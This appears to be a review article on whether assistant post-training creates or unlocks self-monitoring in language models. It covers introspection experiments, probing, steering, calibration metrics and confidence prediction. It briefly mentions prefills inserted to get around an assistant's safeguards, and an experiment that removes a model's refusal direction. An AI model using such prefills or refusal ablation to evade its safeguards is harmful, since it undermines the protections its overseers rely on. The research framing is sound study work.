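# Does Assistant Post-Training Create Self-Monitoring in Language Models, or Unlock What Was Already There?

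## Base models, assistant training and the two hypotheses

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers train an assistant in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict text from a very large corpus, which produces a base model. Post-training then makes the base model answer questions, follow instructions and keep to one default character, the assistant persona.

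Some post-trained assistants appear to monitor themselves. They can state how likely an answer is to be right, decline questions about people they have no information on, tell their own writing from another model's, and occasionally report that a researcher has tampered with their internal activity. It is unclear whether the base model already had these abilities or post-training created them. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls the effect of post-training on such abilities "not yet well-established". Their origin affects how far developers can strengthen them, or accidentally remove them, by changing post-training.

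### From text predictor to assistant

A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a fixed corpus, and its own output is never added to that corpus. At each position, training raises the probability that the model gives to the token that actually came next. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens). A base model therefore treats a question as part of a document to continue. It may answer the question, or it may add more questions, as if the text were an exam paper.

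The Olmo 3 family from the Allen Institute for AI is a convenient example because its developers released the training data and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the model's weights). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, a "midtraining" phase on 100 billion tokens of selected material, and a further phase on long documents. Post-training then has three stages.

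Supervised finetuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example replies. The loss is much the same as in pretraining, but it normally applies only to the assistant's side of the conversation. For the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model in this family, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports about 2.2 million examples, some from OpenAI's GPT models.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected; the same model had about 260,000 pairs. Training widens the following margin, where π is the model in training and π₀ a frozen copy from before the stage:

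[log π(preferred) − log π₀(preferred)] − [log π(rejected) − log π₀(rejected)]

Only the contrast counts. The preferred reply need not be good, and the model need not have written either one.

In reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes its own replies, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Olmo 3's RL relies heavily on rewards for results that a program can verify, such as a correct solution to a maths problem. RL is the only one of the three stages in which the model learns from text it has just produced.

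To see what these stages change inside the network, researchers look at its activations. These are the lists of numbers that each of the model's several dozen layers computes, one list for each token position. The computation at a position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, on the activations to test what information they contain. They can also steer the model by adding a chosen pattern to its activations while it runs and observing how the output changes. The pattern could be, for example, the average difference between the model's activations on texts about bread and on other texts.

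### Signal, report pathway and behaviour

Self-monitoring here means using information about one's own knowledge, outputs or internal state to guide an answer or a report. It consists of a signal, a report pathway and a behaviour. For example, when a user asks about an obscure footballer, the model's activations may differ depending on whether it has facts about that name. This difference is the signal. Later computation may turn the signal into a tendency to decline, which is the report pathway. The behaviour is the sentence the user reads, "I don't know who that is."

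The behaviour can occur without a signal. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer because its training included that sentence, without inspecting itself. A network can also contain a signal that does not reach the answer. The clearest demonstration involves judgments about the world rather than about the model. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions whether negated statements about cities and countries were true. He scored the answers with d′, which measures how well they separate true statements from false ones. Zero means guessing, and a negative value means that the answers tend to be reversed. Probes decoded the truth perfectly in every base model, equivalent to a d′ of 4.54 in this test. Yet the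 base version of Apertus, an open Swiss model, scored −0.88 in its answers, and that of OLMo 2 scored 0.80. After SFT, they scored 4.54 and 3.36. Both models already had the information before SFT but failed to use it in their answers.

Self-monitoring requires less than introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) requires privileged access for introspection in a strong sense, meaning that the report depends on internal states beyond what the input alone provides. It also requires second-order computation, meaning that the model represents something about its own first-order processing, such as "I produced this answer by guessing". Lindsey similarly requires that the report be accurate, depend causally on the state it describes, not rest on the model reading its own earlier output, and come from an internal representation of the state as a state. Well-calibrated confidence can fail most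 of these criteria and still count as self-monitoring.

### Two hypotheses and two outcomes they leave out

According to the elicitation hypothesis, a model learns self-monitoring in pretraining, and post-training only makes it visible in the model's behavior. According to the acquisition hypothesis, post-training creates self-monitoring mechanisms that the base model lacks. Each hypothesis is a claim about a particular ability, so one may be right about recognizing unfamiliar names and the other about detecting tampered activations.

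Both hypotheses can also be partly right about the same ability. Suppose a base model has an internal signal that it doesn't know an answer, but no computation leads from that signal to the words "I don't know" until SFT adds one. The elicitation hypothesis is then right about the signal, and the acquisition hypothesis is right about the pathway from the signal to the words. Under a strict version of elicitation, the pathway must also already exist in the base model, idle or serving some other purpose, so that a prompt or a slight push brings out the behaviour without adding new computation. Much of the disagreement in the literature depends on which version an author has in mind.

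Neither hypothesis allows for the possibility that post-training damages self-monitoring. In Laubrock's other main test, models judged whether a human or an AI had written a German text. Post-training lowered their sensitivity (d′) by 0.34 on average, although probes still separated the texts well. This task is related to self-monitoring but doesn't measure it directly. Cacioli's study of base and instruction-tuned Llama 3 models, which Liu and colleagues summarise, comes closer. The two versions did almost equally well at the task, but the tuned models' confidence captured slightly less of the information behind their answers, especially in science. Weak self-monitoring in an assistant therefore doesn't show that its base model was weak too.

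Post-training may also create what the model then monitors. A base model can continue a text in the voice of a chemist, a troll or a court reporter, and on one common view it is a simulator with no identity of its own. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, point out that post-training singles out one character to train. They tested whether models are more confident when continuing their own text than when continuing other models' text. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the effect was essentially absent at the base stage and appeared with SFT. SFT could have taught the model to recognise its own text. It could also have made the model a consistent author, with the effect then coming from a general sensitivity to predictable text that the model already had. Both hypotheses assume that what the model monitors existed before post-training, but the model's own style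 and intentions may not have.

### What each kind of training rewards

Self-monitoring might be expected in a base model because it should help the model predict text. Cross-entropy loss is high when a model puts too much probability on one continuation and the text goes another way, so training favours probabilities that match how often the model is right. Tracking surprise should help too because, as Lindsey notes, how likely recent tokens were is informative about how predictable the coming text will be. Asvin G. and Lindsey found activations in the base version of Llama 3.1 70B that track how surprising the latest token was. When they made this base model write cautiously, always favouring its likeliest tokens, its predictions grew steadily more confident as the unsurprising text accumulated. Lindsey also argues, more speculatively, that because pretraining text is full of characters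 who report their thoughts, a model will predict those reports better if it represents a character's state of mind and can put it into words.

However, a base model predicts other people's words. Suppose an almanac gives the birth date of a minor politician, which the compiler knew but the model does not. The model will spread its probability over many dates, which is the right response to the loss, but "I don't know" will remain a very unlikely continuation because almanacs do not contain it. The forum post *Ways training incentivizes and disincentivizes introspection in LLMs* extends the point to questions about the model itself. Training rewards the answer in the corpus, whatever the model might have observed by looking inward, so a model capable of introspection could learn never to use it when asked. The post's example is counting the tokens in a sentence, which models get wrong even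 though the number is arguably a salient property of their input. A commenter doubted that training gives models any reason to keep an exact count. Asvin G. and Lindsey also object that a model never sees the consequences of its outputs in pretraining, so it has no incentive to model them or to recognise its own text.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because those in favour mostly concern the signal and those against mostly concern the pathway from the signal to a first-person report. Together they predict a base model that carries usable information about its own uncertainty but has had little training pressure to report it.

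Post-training changes the incentives for self-monitoring, though not all in one direction. Under RL, a model that notices it cannot answer, and says so, may avoid a penalty for a wrong guess. Recognizing its own words could also protect an assistant against prefills, text that someone else inserts as the start of its reply, often to get around its safeguards. SFT, however, still trains the model to imitate, so it learns to express doubt where the writer of the example reply did, even though that writer's gaps in knowledge differ from its own. Feedback from the model's own actions does not explain everything either, since Asvin G. and Lindsey saw own-text recognition arise under SFT and DPO, both of which can train entirely on text the model did not write.

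Assistant training may also teach stock denials of having inner states. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) found the phrase "as an AI language model" roughly 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion tokens in one instruction-tuning dataset. A model that has learned such phrases may deny noticing anything, whatever its activations contain. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) tested this on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, by planting a concept in its activations and asking whether it detected one. After the researchers removed the direction in its activations that drives refusals, correct detections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%.

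Denials may have causes other than post-training, though. *Latent Introspection* (2026), which found detection signals that appear in a model's middle layers but fade before the output, lists two. Any model trained on human writing may assign a low probability to claims of introspection, or the question may be so unfamiliar that the model answers "no" by default.

### Five tests and their weaknesses

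Researchers have five main ways to find out what a base model already has.

| Test | What a positive result shows | What a negative result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the base model with worked examples | It has a signal and a usable pathway, unless the examples gave the answer away | Little by itself: the ability may be missing, or the model may have misread the question |
| Probing its activations | The information is present, whether or not the model uses it | A simple classifier cannot find the information; a more complex code may still hold it |
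| Training it lightly | The ability was within easy reach | This particular training did not bring it out |
| Comparing checkpoints stage by stage | The stage at which the behaviour first appears | The behaviour did not change, though the internals may have |
| Intervening on activations | The altered activations help to cause the behaviour | The model does not use that information at that place, or the intervention was too weak or badly aimed |

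Failure under prompting is the most common result and the hardest to interpret. A base model won't necessarily treat "you" as referring to itself, and it may not follow the question's format. In Laubrock's experiments, the base versions of Gemma 3 gave only 18 to 32% of their probability to the two permitted answer words. The OLMo 2 and Apertus base models answered "False" to almost every negated statement, even though their activations separated true from false without error. Macar and colleagues found a similar pattern when they wrote their planted-concept test as a plain-text dialogue for the Gemma base model. It claimed to detect a concept in about 40% of trials where one had been planted and in 42.3% of trials where none had. The model may have had no signal of the concept, or it may have been writing a scene in which an AI sometimes says yes.

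Researchers have used the language of both hypotheses to describe the same kind of null result. Lindsey also found that base models made correct detections no more often than they raised false alarms, and concluded that post-training is key to "eliciting" the ability. Macar and colleagues write that it "emerges" from post-training, and support this with a circuit analysis that did not find the mechanism in base models. They also call the ability "underelicited", but by this they mean that the finished assistant can do more than it shows.

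Probes avoid the problem of misread questions because the model does not have to answer anything. But they pick up anything that predicts the label. A probe that separates a model's correct answers from its errors may be detecting which questions are hard for everyone. In Laubrock's authorship test, classifiers given only word sequences separated human from AI texts well, so a successful probe there shows only that the model processed the text.

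In light training, researchers finetune the base model on a few hundred or a few thousand examples and check whether its performance jumps. If it does, they infer that the training connected parts that already existed, because so little data cannot build a complex ability. Laubrock's training study partly supports this inference. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the finetuning data of OLMo 2 7B raised the d′ of its authorship judgments on unseen news from −0.30 to 4.28, and its judgments also improved on newspaper and textbook material from other sources. Random labels produced no comparable improvement. But on short chat messages, the same training pushed the model's answers below chance, to a d′ of −0.58, because the features that mark AI-written news do not mark AI-written chat in the same way. The training examples had determined which of the available cues the model used.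 Similarly, a base model that passes a self-monitoring test after 2,000 examples may have learned to use an existing signal about itself, or it may have learned a shortcut based on the questions.

A smaller experiment has the same ambiguity. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports finetuning Qwen3-8B to begin its replies to 500 questions with arbitrary labels. The model could then say what its first word was likely to be, though it had never been trained on that question. It might have been predicting its own behavior, or training might have tied each label to its prompt so firmly that any question about the prompt elicited the label.

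Light training is more informative when the intervention is too small to add much new computation. Macar and colleagues trained a single fixed vector, added to the activations, and raised detection of concepts outside its training set by 75 percentage points. Such a vector can redirect existing computation but can hardly replace it. However, they did this to a finished assistant, so the result is not evidence about the base model. Varying the training method also helps, because failure under one method proves little. After DPO on 5,000 preference pairs, the SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3.1 32B had a detection rate 14.4 points above its false alarm rate. After ordinary finetuning on just the preferred replies, its detection rate was 13.5 points below its false alarm rate.

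Checkpoint comparisons show when an ability appears, provided that the first checkpoint precedes assistant training. Recent base models meet this condition only partly. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and thinking traces in midtraining, so the Olmo 3 base model has already seen the kind of material used in post-training. *Who Put the I in AI?* addresses this by adding Pythia, an older family whose corpus predates the spread of assistant transcripts. The training stages are also not fully separate. SFT for the 7B Instruct model starts from a checkpoint that had already been through SFT for reasoning, and each stage changes both the data and the training method. However, Olmo 3 includes versions that go straight from the base model to RL, which lets researchers check whether an effect needs the earlier stages.

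Interventions come closest to showing that a model uses a signal. Patching copies activations from one checkpoint into another as both process the same prompt. When Laubrock copied the SFT model's activations into the Apertus base model halfway up the network, at the positions after a negated statement, d′ rose from −0.87 to 4.15, the level of the SFT model. The base model's upper layers could evidently use a correct reading when given one. He cautions that such a patch copies everything those positions have gathered from the layers below, so it shows where two checkpoints differ but not which computation produces the difference.

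Steering can also show that a pattern found by a probe has little effect on the model's output. Asvin G. and Lindsey could decode from Llama's activations both how uncertain its next prediction was and how surprising the last token had been. Pushing the activations along the uncertainty pattern barely changed the spread of the model's predictions, while pushing them along the surprise pattern changed it in the expected direction.

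## Calibration of answer probabilities before and after post-training

A language model assigns a probability to every answer it gives, and researchers can compare these probabilities with how often the model is right. The model does not have to answer questions about itself, so the test works on base models as well as assistants. Base models are usually well calibrated, while their post-trained versions are usually less so, mainly because they are overconfident.

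### Measuring calibration

The standard measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It assigns 90% probability to its answers on 60 of them and gets 45 (75%) right. It assigns 50% probability to its answers on the other 40 and gets 22 (55%) right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

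A low ECE does not guarantee that the confidence is useful. This model gets 67% of the questions right, so if it were 67% confident every time, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would not help anyone decide which answers to trust. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) lists this among ECE's weaknesses, along with its sensitivity to the choice of bins.

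Many studies therefore also report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random confidence scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. The model in the example has an AUROC of 0.61, and the version that is always 67% confident has 0.5. AUROC depends only on how the answers rank by confidence, so relabelling the 90% answers as 75% and the 50% answers as 55% would reduce ECE to zero but leave AUROC at 0.61. A model's confidence can thus separate right answers from wrong ones well even when it doesn't match the model's accuracy.

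### Early findings

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic's base models of up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, so that each answer was a single token. The largest models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. Replacing one option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

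The same paper includes a quick experiment on assistants made from these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that people are likely to prefer. The assistants looked badly miscalibrated, but setting their temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three different evaluations. Temperature, T, flattens or sharpens a model's probabilities by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to one. If a model gives 97% to one option and 1% to each of three others, a temperature of 2.5 reduces the 97% to about 68%. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive RL might damage calibration in ways that changing the temperature cannot fix.

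OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) also documented the effect of RLHF on calibration, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite it as evidence that calibration can worsen even as accuracy improves. They reviewed nine recent model reports, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3, and found no calibration results in any of them. Most of the evidence since the GPT-4 report comes from outside researchers working on open-weight models, which are generally smaller than the leading assistants.

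Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, examined which training stage worsens calibration. They finetuned LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, on either Alpaca, a set of example replies generated by an OpenAI model, or OpenAssistant, a set written by volunteers. Calibration generally got worse with each pass through the data, and it worsened more with Alpaca, possibly because Alpaca's examples are so alike. Applying RLHF to the Alpaca-trained model then added little further calibration error.

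This result shifted suspicion from RLHF to SFT, but it is weak evidence that RLHF does not harm calibration. Zhu and colleagues ran the RLHF stage with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. They had found that LoRA limits the damage from SFT, so it may have limited any damage from RLHF too.

### Why text prediction could produce calibrated answers

Cross-entropy loss directly rewards good probabilities for single tokens, so calibration on lettered options is not very surprising. Calibration on free answers is more surprising, because the loss treats "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" as separate strings, regardless of their common meaning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) offers a theory of why base models might still be calibrated about meanings.

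They sample 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and group the answers that mean the same thing. The share of answers in the largest group is the model's semantic confidence, so if 35 of the 50 mean Paris, its confidence is 70%. The model counts as right if the largest group matches the correct answer. It is semantically calibrated if it is right on 70% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 70%, and likewise at every other level.

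Now suppose that a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 70%. A simple rule would improve its predictions on those questions by scaling down the probability of every answer in the largest group until the group totals 60%, and scaling up the rest to compensate. The part of the loss that depends on the group's total would fall from about 0.696 to 0.673, and the rest of the loss would not change. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, in general, a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no rule that adjusts the largest group according to semantic confidence can lower the loss.

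A miscalibrated model could still be improved, and Nakkiran and colleagues then assume that pretraining makes every improvement the model could easily learn. Błasiok and colleagues had earlier proved a related result for idealised training, in which the optimiser finds the best network of a given size. Real pretraining is not guaranteed to find that network, but the assumption is still plausible because it does not require the model to be the best possible overall.

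The remaining step is to show that the correction is easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so to make Paris answers less likely it must adjust its probabilities from the first token onwards. The right adjustment depends on how likely the model is to end up with a Paris answer in any wording, so the model needs an estimate of its own distribution of answers before it writes anything. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if such estimates are available at each point in the answer, a small extra circuit can compute the corrected token probabilities. They have not proved that training would find this circuit.

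In this theory, a model "knows" its answer distribution if it can easily compute from the question how likely it is to give each answer. It can do this without knowing which answer is correct. The theory predicts that a base model with this knowledge will be calibrated, but it doesn't rule out a calibrated model that lacks this knowledge.

To test whether calibration is linked to a model's ability to predict its own answers, Nakkiran and colleagues added small LoRA modules to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models, which ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each module to give final answers immediately, in the same proportions as the model's own sampled answers. Models whose modules learned this well also tended to be well calibrated. The test doesn't show that the original models were already estimating these proportions, since the modules may have learned some of this during training.

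### What the evaluations found

The theory predicts that base models are well calibrated when they answer directly, but it doesn't predict this for models trained with RL or DPO. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematical datasets (GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2) and two factual ones (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). Every prompt included five worked examples that showed the models whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a sentence, or after step-by-step reasoning.

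Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, even those with fewer than a billion parameters. More accurate models were no better calibrated, contrary to the trend Kadavath and colleagues saw on multiple-choice questions. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, and usually overconfident.

Chain-of-thought (step-by-step) reasoning broke calibration even in base models, which became underconfident on maths problems. Their most common answer to a GSM8K problem was almost always right, but it often made up only a small share of their responses because different lines of reasoning led to different answers. The theory predicts this kind of failure, because a model that has to work through a problem cannot predict its final answer before it starts. Good calibration in a base model is therefore evidence only about questions it can answer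 immediately, not problems it has to work out.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared training stages for one model family. The base Mistral 7B and a version with only SFT were both better calibrated than a version with SFT and DPO. They attribute this to the loss function, since SFT keeps the cross-entropy loss used in pretraining and DPO does not.

Other studies have found that SFT also harms calibration. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, finetuned Llama, Gemma and Mistral models on a public set of example replies, and the models' calibration on multiple-choice questions got worse. They suggest that finetuning makes a model's internal features less varied. Their result may conflict with the earlier Mistral result partly because they measured calibration on lettered options, while the earlier study grouped free answers by meaning.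 But cross-entropy loss should produce calibration only on text like the training data, and SFT data is a narrow set of conversations that differs from the test questions, so training with this loss is probably not enough to protect calibration.

### Separating tuning from the chat template

Assistants normally receive their input in a chat template, a fixed format that marks the user's and the assistant's turns. Base models receive plain text, so a simple comparison of the two mixes the effect of training with that of the format. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated these effects by also testing the tuned models without the template. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and computed ECE over the probabilities of all four options, so their figures are not directly comparable with those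 from other studies.

| ECE on MMLU (Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues) | Base model | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Tuning alone raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.131 on average, and the template added another 0.027. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 and 1.1 percentage points respectively. Tuning barely changed the ECE of the larger Llama model but multiplied that of the smaller Gemma model by six. Post-training recipes differ between developers, and these results suggest that post-training does not have to cause severe miscalibration.

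The template also affects how models judge an answer already in the conversation. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed tuned models the same answer as either the assistant's own or the user's, and measured the probability that the models gave to its being true. This probability was 15.8 points higher on average when the answer was presented as the assistant's. An assistant's confidence thus depends partly on who appears to have given the answer.

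*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts the errors that models make with at least 95% confidence. On 22,267 factual questions, five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters each made between 38 and 104 such errors, while their tuned versions each made between 560 and 2,061. Expected calibration error (ECE) also rose, for example from 0.017 to 0.264 in Mistral Nemo 12B.

They conclude that changes to the weights explain most of the increase, but their own counts are more mixed. In a separate comparison, the Mistral 7B base model made 63 confident errors. The tuned version made 864 with plain prompts and 1,630 with the chat template, so about half of the increase appeared without the template. That share was about a third for Qwen3 8B and 15% for Llama 3 8B. Even with plain prompts, the tuned models made 4.1 to 13.7 times as many confident errors as their base models.

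Two features of the study may exaggerate the effect. Confidence was an average over all tokens in the reply, so predictable words in a chatty answer could raise it. The tuned models were also 8 to 11 points less accurate than their base models in this study, whereas tuning raised accuracy on MMLU. A drop in accuracy makes a model look more overconfident even if its confidence stays the same.

### Whether the signal survives

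If post-training distorts only the scale of confidence, a tuned model should still be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, found that this largely holds. They tested five assistants from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GLM-4 families on seven tasks. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label or, for free answers, the probability of "Yes" when they asked the model whether its answer was correct. Average AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.81, although ECE was as high as 0.26. They didn't test the base versions, so post-training may have removed some of the models' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Cacioli's comparison of Llama 3 models, mentioned earlier, did find a small loss.

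*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports similar evidence from activations. Probes that separate true from false statements made fewer errors on post-trained versions of Olmo 3 than on the base models, at both model sizes and with every number of labelled training examples tested. Whether a statement is true differs from how likely the model is to be right, but the two are closely related, and post-training evidently did not erase the information about truth.

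A model can keep information that its output distribution no longer matches, as a sampling experiment in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) shows. Models were asked to produce answers in specified proportions, and the error was the share of probability that was misplaced, on a scale from 0 to 1. Tuned models had higher error than their base models, by 0.15 for Llama, 0.26 for Mistral and 0.34 for Qwen. In OLMo 2, the error grew at every post-training stage. The base models were also unreliable, and all of them failed when there were five options, so tuning made an existing weakness worse.

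The strongest evidence that post-training makes a model's uncertainty less useful for detecting its errors comes from Huang, Li and colleagues. They measured uncertainty by how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly. This measure separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but 0.51 in tuned models, hardly better than chance. In 68% of their confident errors, the tuned models kept producing the same false answer.

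However, repeated sampling is a coarse measure of confidence when a model's probabilities are sharpened. If a model gives its answer to one question 99% probability and its answer to another 97%, ten samples will probably all agree for both questions, hiding a difference that remains in the exact probabilities. Huang, Li and colleagues also describe the resampling in connection with confident errors, and a low AUROC would be unsurprising if they calculated it only on answers selected for high confidence. Users who see only the text still lose information, because asking the assistant again will not reveal its uncertainty.

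They also looked at where the overconfidence arises by converting the activations at each layer of Mistral 7B into word probabilities. A wrong answer's lead over its rivals stayed near zero until roughly the last 15% of the layers, then grew sharply. This fits the idea that a late stage of processing exaggerates the scale. But confident right and wrong answers developed similarly in the earlier layers, so this method revealed no hidden sign of error. A trained probe might find one, since it can detect information that doesn't favor particular words.

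Adjusting the temperature restores the tuned model's calibration, which supports the view that self-monitoring survives post-training. The same temperature is applied to every question, so it can't add information about which questions are hard. With two options, it cannot change how a model's answers rank by confidence, and with more options it usually changes the ranking only slightly. If the adjusted model is right about 60% of the time at 60% confidence and 90% of the time at 90%, the tuned model must already have distinguished between those questions. Kadavath and colleagues plotted accuracy at each level of confidence, which is more convincing than a low expected calibration error (ECE) alone, since a temperature that moved every confidence towards the average accuracy would also lower ECE.

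Adjusting the temperature cannot show that the tuned model kept everything the base model had. It also does not show that the assistant can use the signal, because someone else chooses the temperature, normally by checking the model's answers against correct ones. *SupportCal* (2026) describes a method that needs no correct answers. It chooses the temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities closest to those of its base model. It gives less weight to questions on which the two models disagree, depending on how much support the tuned model's answer has from the base model and others. This method treats the base model as the better guide to confidence, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that post-training creates the signal.

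The evidence suggests that the calibration of answer probabilities survives post-training, with some loss. The evidence that the variety of sampled answers survives is much weaker. These findings count against the acquisition hypothesis, which holds that post-training creates this ability. They don't fit the usual picture of elicitation well either, since post-training tends to obscure a signal that was easier to read in the base model.

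### Training that restores calibration

Several recent methods are meant to prevent or reverse the damage to calibration. Label smoothing changes the SFT target so that the model learns to give the next token in the training text slightly less than 100% probability and spread the rest over the other tokens. Huang, Lu and Zeng found that it reduced calibration error with little effect on accuracy, though it helped 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 models much less than the 8-billion one. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports lower calibration error with label smoothing for every combination of model and dataset tested.

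Huang, Li and colleagues modified DPO to limit how far training can widen the margin between the preferred and rejected replies, depending on the model's uncertainty. In Mistral 7B, this removed up to 35% (850) of the confident errors that ordinary DPO produced. That implies about 1,560 remained, compared with 97 for the base model in their main test. Other methods work on models after alignment. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) generalises temperature scaling and compares the result with calibration-aware finetuning, a 2025 method that trains the model again with calibration as part of the objective.

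Xie and colleagues obtained a larger improvement with more SFT. They took Qwen3-4B, which had already gone through RL, and trained it on seven tasks and on questions about whether its own answers were correct. For the maths and trivia tasks, they trained it on correct answers that it had written itself. ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034 and average AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879, while RL and DPO on the same data made the model's confidence less reliable. The rise in AUROC means that SFT made the model's confidence better at separating correct answers from wrong ones, as well as correcting its scale. Since the training covered the same tasks as the test, the model may have learned which kinds of question it tends to get wrong.

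RL can also improve calibration if the reward is designed to do so. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) rewards the model when the confidence it puts into words is accurate. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, instead have the model answer each training question eight times and base the reward on how the answers agree. A correct answer earns more if it agrees with the others, and an incorrect one earns more if it disagrees with them. They prove that this agreement reward does not directly favour switching from a wrong answer to a right one, so a separate reward for correctness is necessary.

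One study trained Llama, Qwen and Mistral models on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts, and tested them on HotpotQA and three other datasets. Average expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.173 to 0.108 for Llama, from 0.259 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.201 to 0.130 for Mistral. AUROC rose for all three models. RL with only the correctness reward left average ECE almost unchanged, so RL does not always make calibration worse, at least in models that were apparently already instruction-tuned.

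The improvement on the other datasets implies that the model uses something in the question or its own activations that predicts failure. The model isn't told which new questions it would get wrong, so without such a signal it could not vary its answers mainly on those questions. The experiment does not show whether the signal dates from pretraining, and the same training on a pure base model would be a better test.

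### Accurate prediction or self-monitoring

A model that gives 80% to option B may only be making a good prediction about which letter comes next, just as a weather forecaster can be well calibrated about rain without monitoring anything about herself. Kadavath and colleagues similarly separate the question of whether an answer is correct, which is about the world, from the question of whether the model can answer, which is about the model.

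Calibrated answer probabilities provide a signal that self-monitoring could use, but they do not by themselves show that the model uses it. Semantic calibration is more suggestive of self-monitoring. According to Nakkiran and colleagues' theory, the model estimates the answer it will give and adjusts its first words accordingly. The estimate is specific to that model, since a model with different knowledge would need a different one. If the theory is right, even a base model uses information about its own future output to guide an answer. This meets the broad definition of self-monitoring, although the model reports nothing.

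Answer distributions also may not measure a stable state of knowledge. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Mapping from Meaning* that some models give very different distributions of answers when the same question is reworded. Sampling one answer to each of six paraphrases predicted whether the model was right better than sampling six answers to a single wording. A model's apparent uncertainty about a fact can therefore depend partly on how the question is phrased.

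The evidence so far, calibration results and the LoRA test, is compatible with a model that predicts text well but has no separate estimate of its upcoming answer. An intervention could provide stronger evidence than more calibration scores. If researchers found such an estimate in the model's activations, they could change it and check whether the first words of the answer shifted as the theory predicts.

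## Stating a confidence and predicting success in advance

Most users see only an assistant's text, not its answer probabilities, so the assistant can warn them about a doubtful answer only by putting its confidence into words. Researchers test this by asking the model to give a numerical confidence alongside its answer, or to predict, before answering, how likely it is to be right. Both tasks require the model to have internal information about whether it is likely to be right and a way to report that information. Training improves performance on both tasks, but it is less clear whether it gives the model new information about what it knows or only teaches it to report information it already had.

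### Predicting success from the question alone

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained base models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. They sampled 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA and counted how many were right. They added a small output unit to the network and trained the whole model to predict the share of correct answers from the question alone.

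On new trivia questions, the 52-billion-parameter model's predictions were well calibrated, and their AUROC for separating questions it could answer from those it could not was 0.864. The predictor also had some success on tasks outside its training.

| AUROC of P(IK), 52B model (Kadavath and colleagues) | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and coding |
|---|---|---|
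| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
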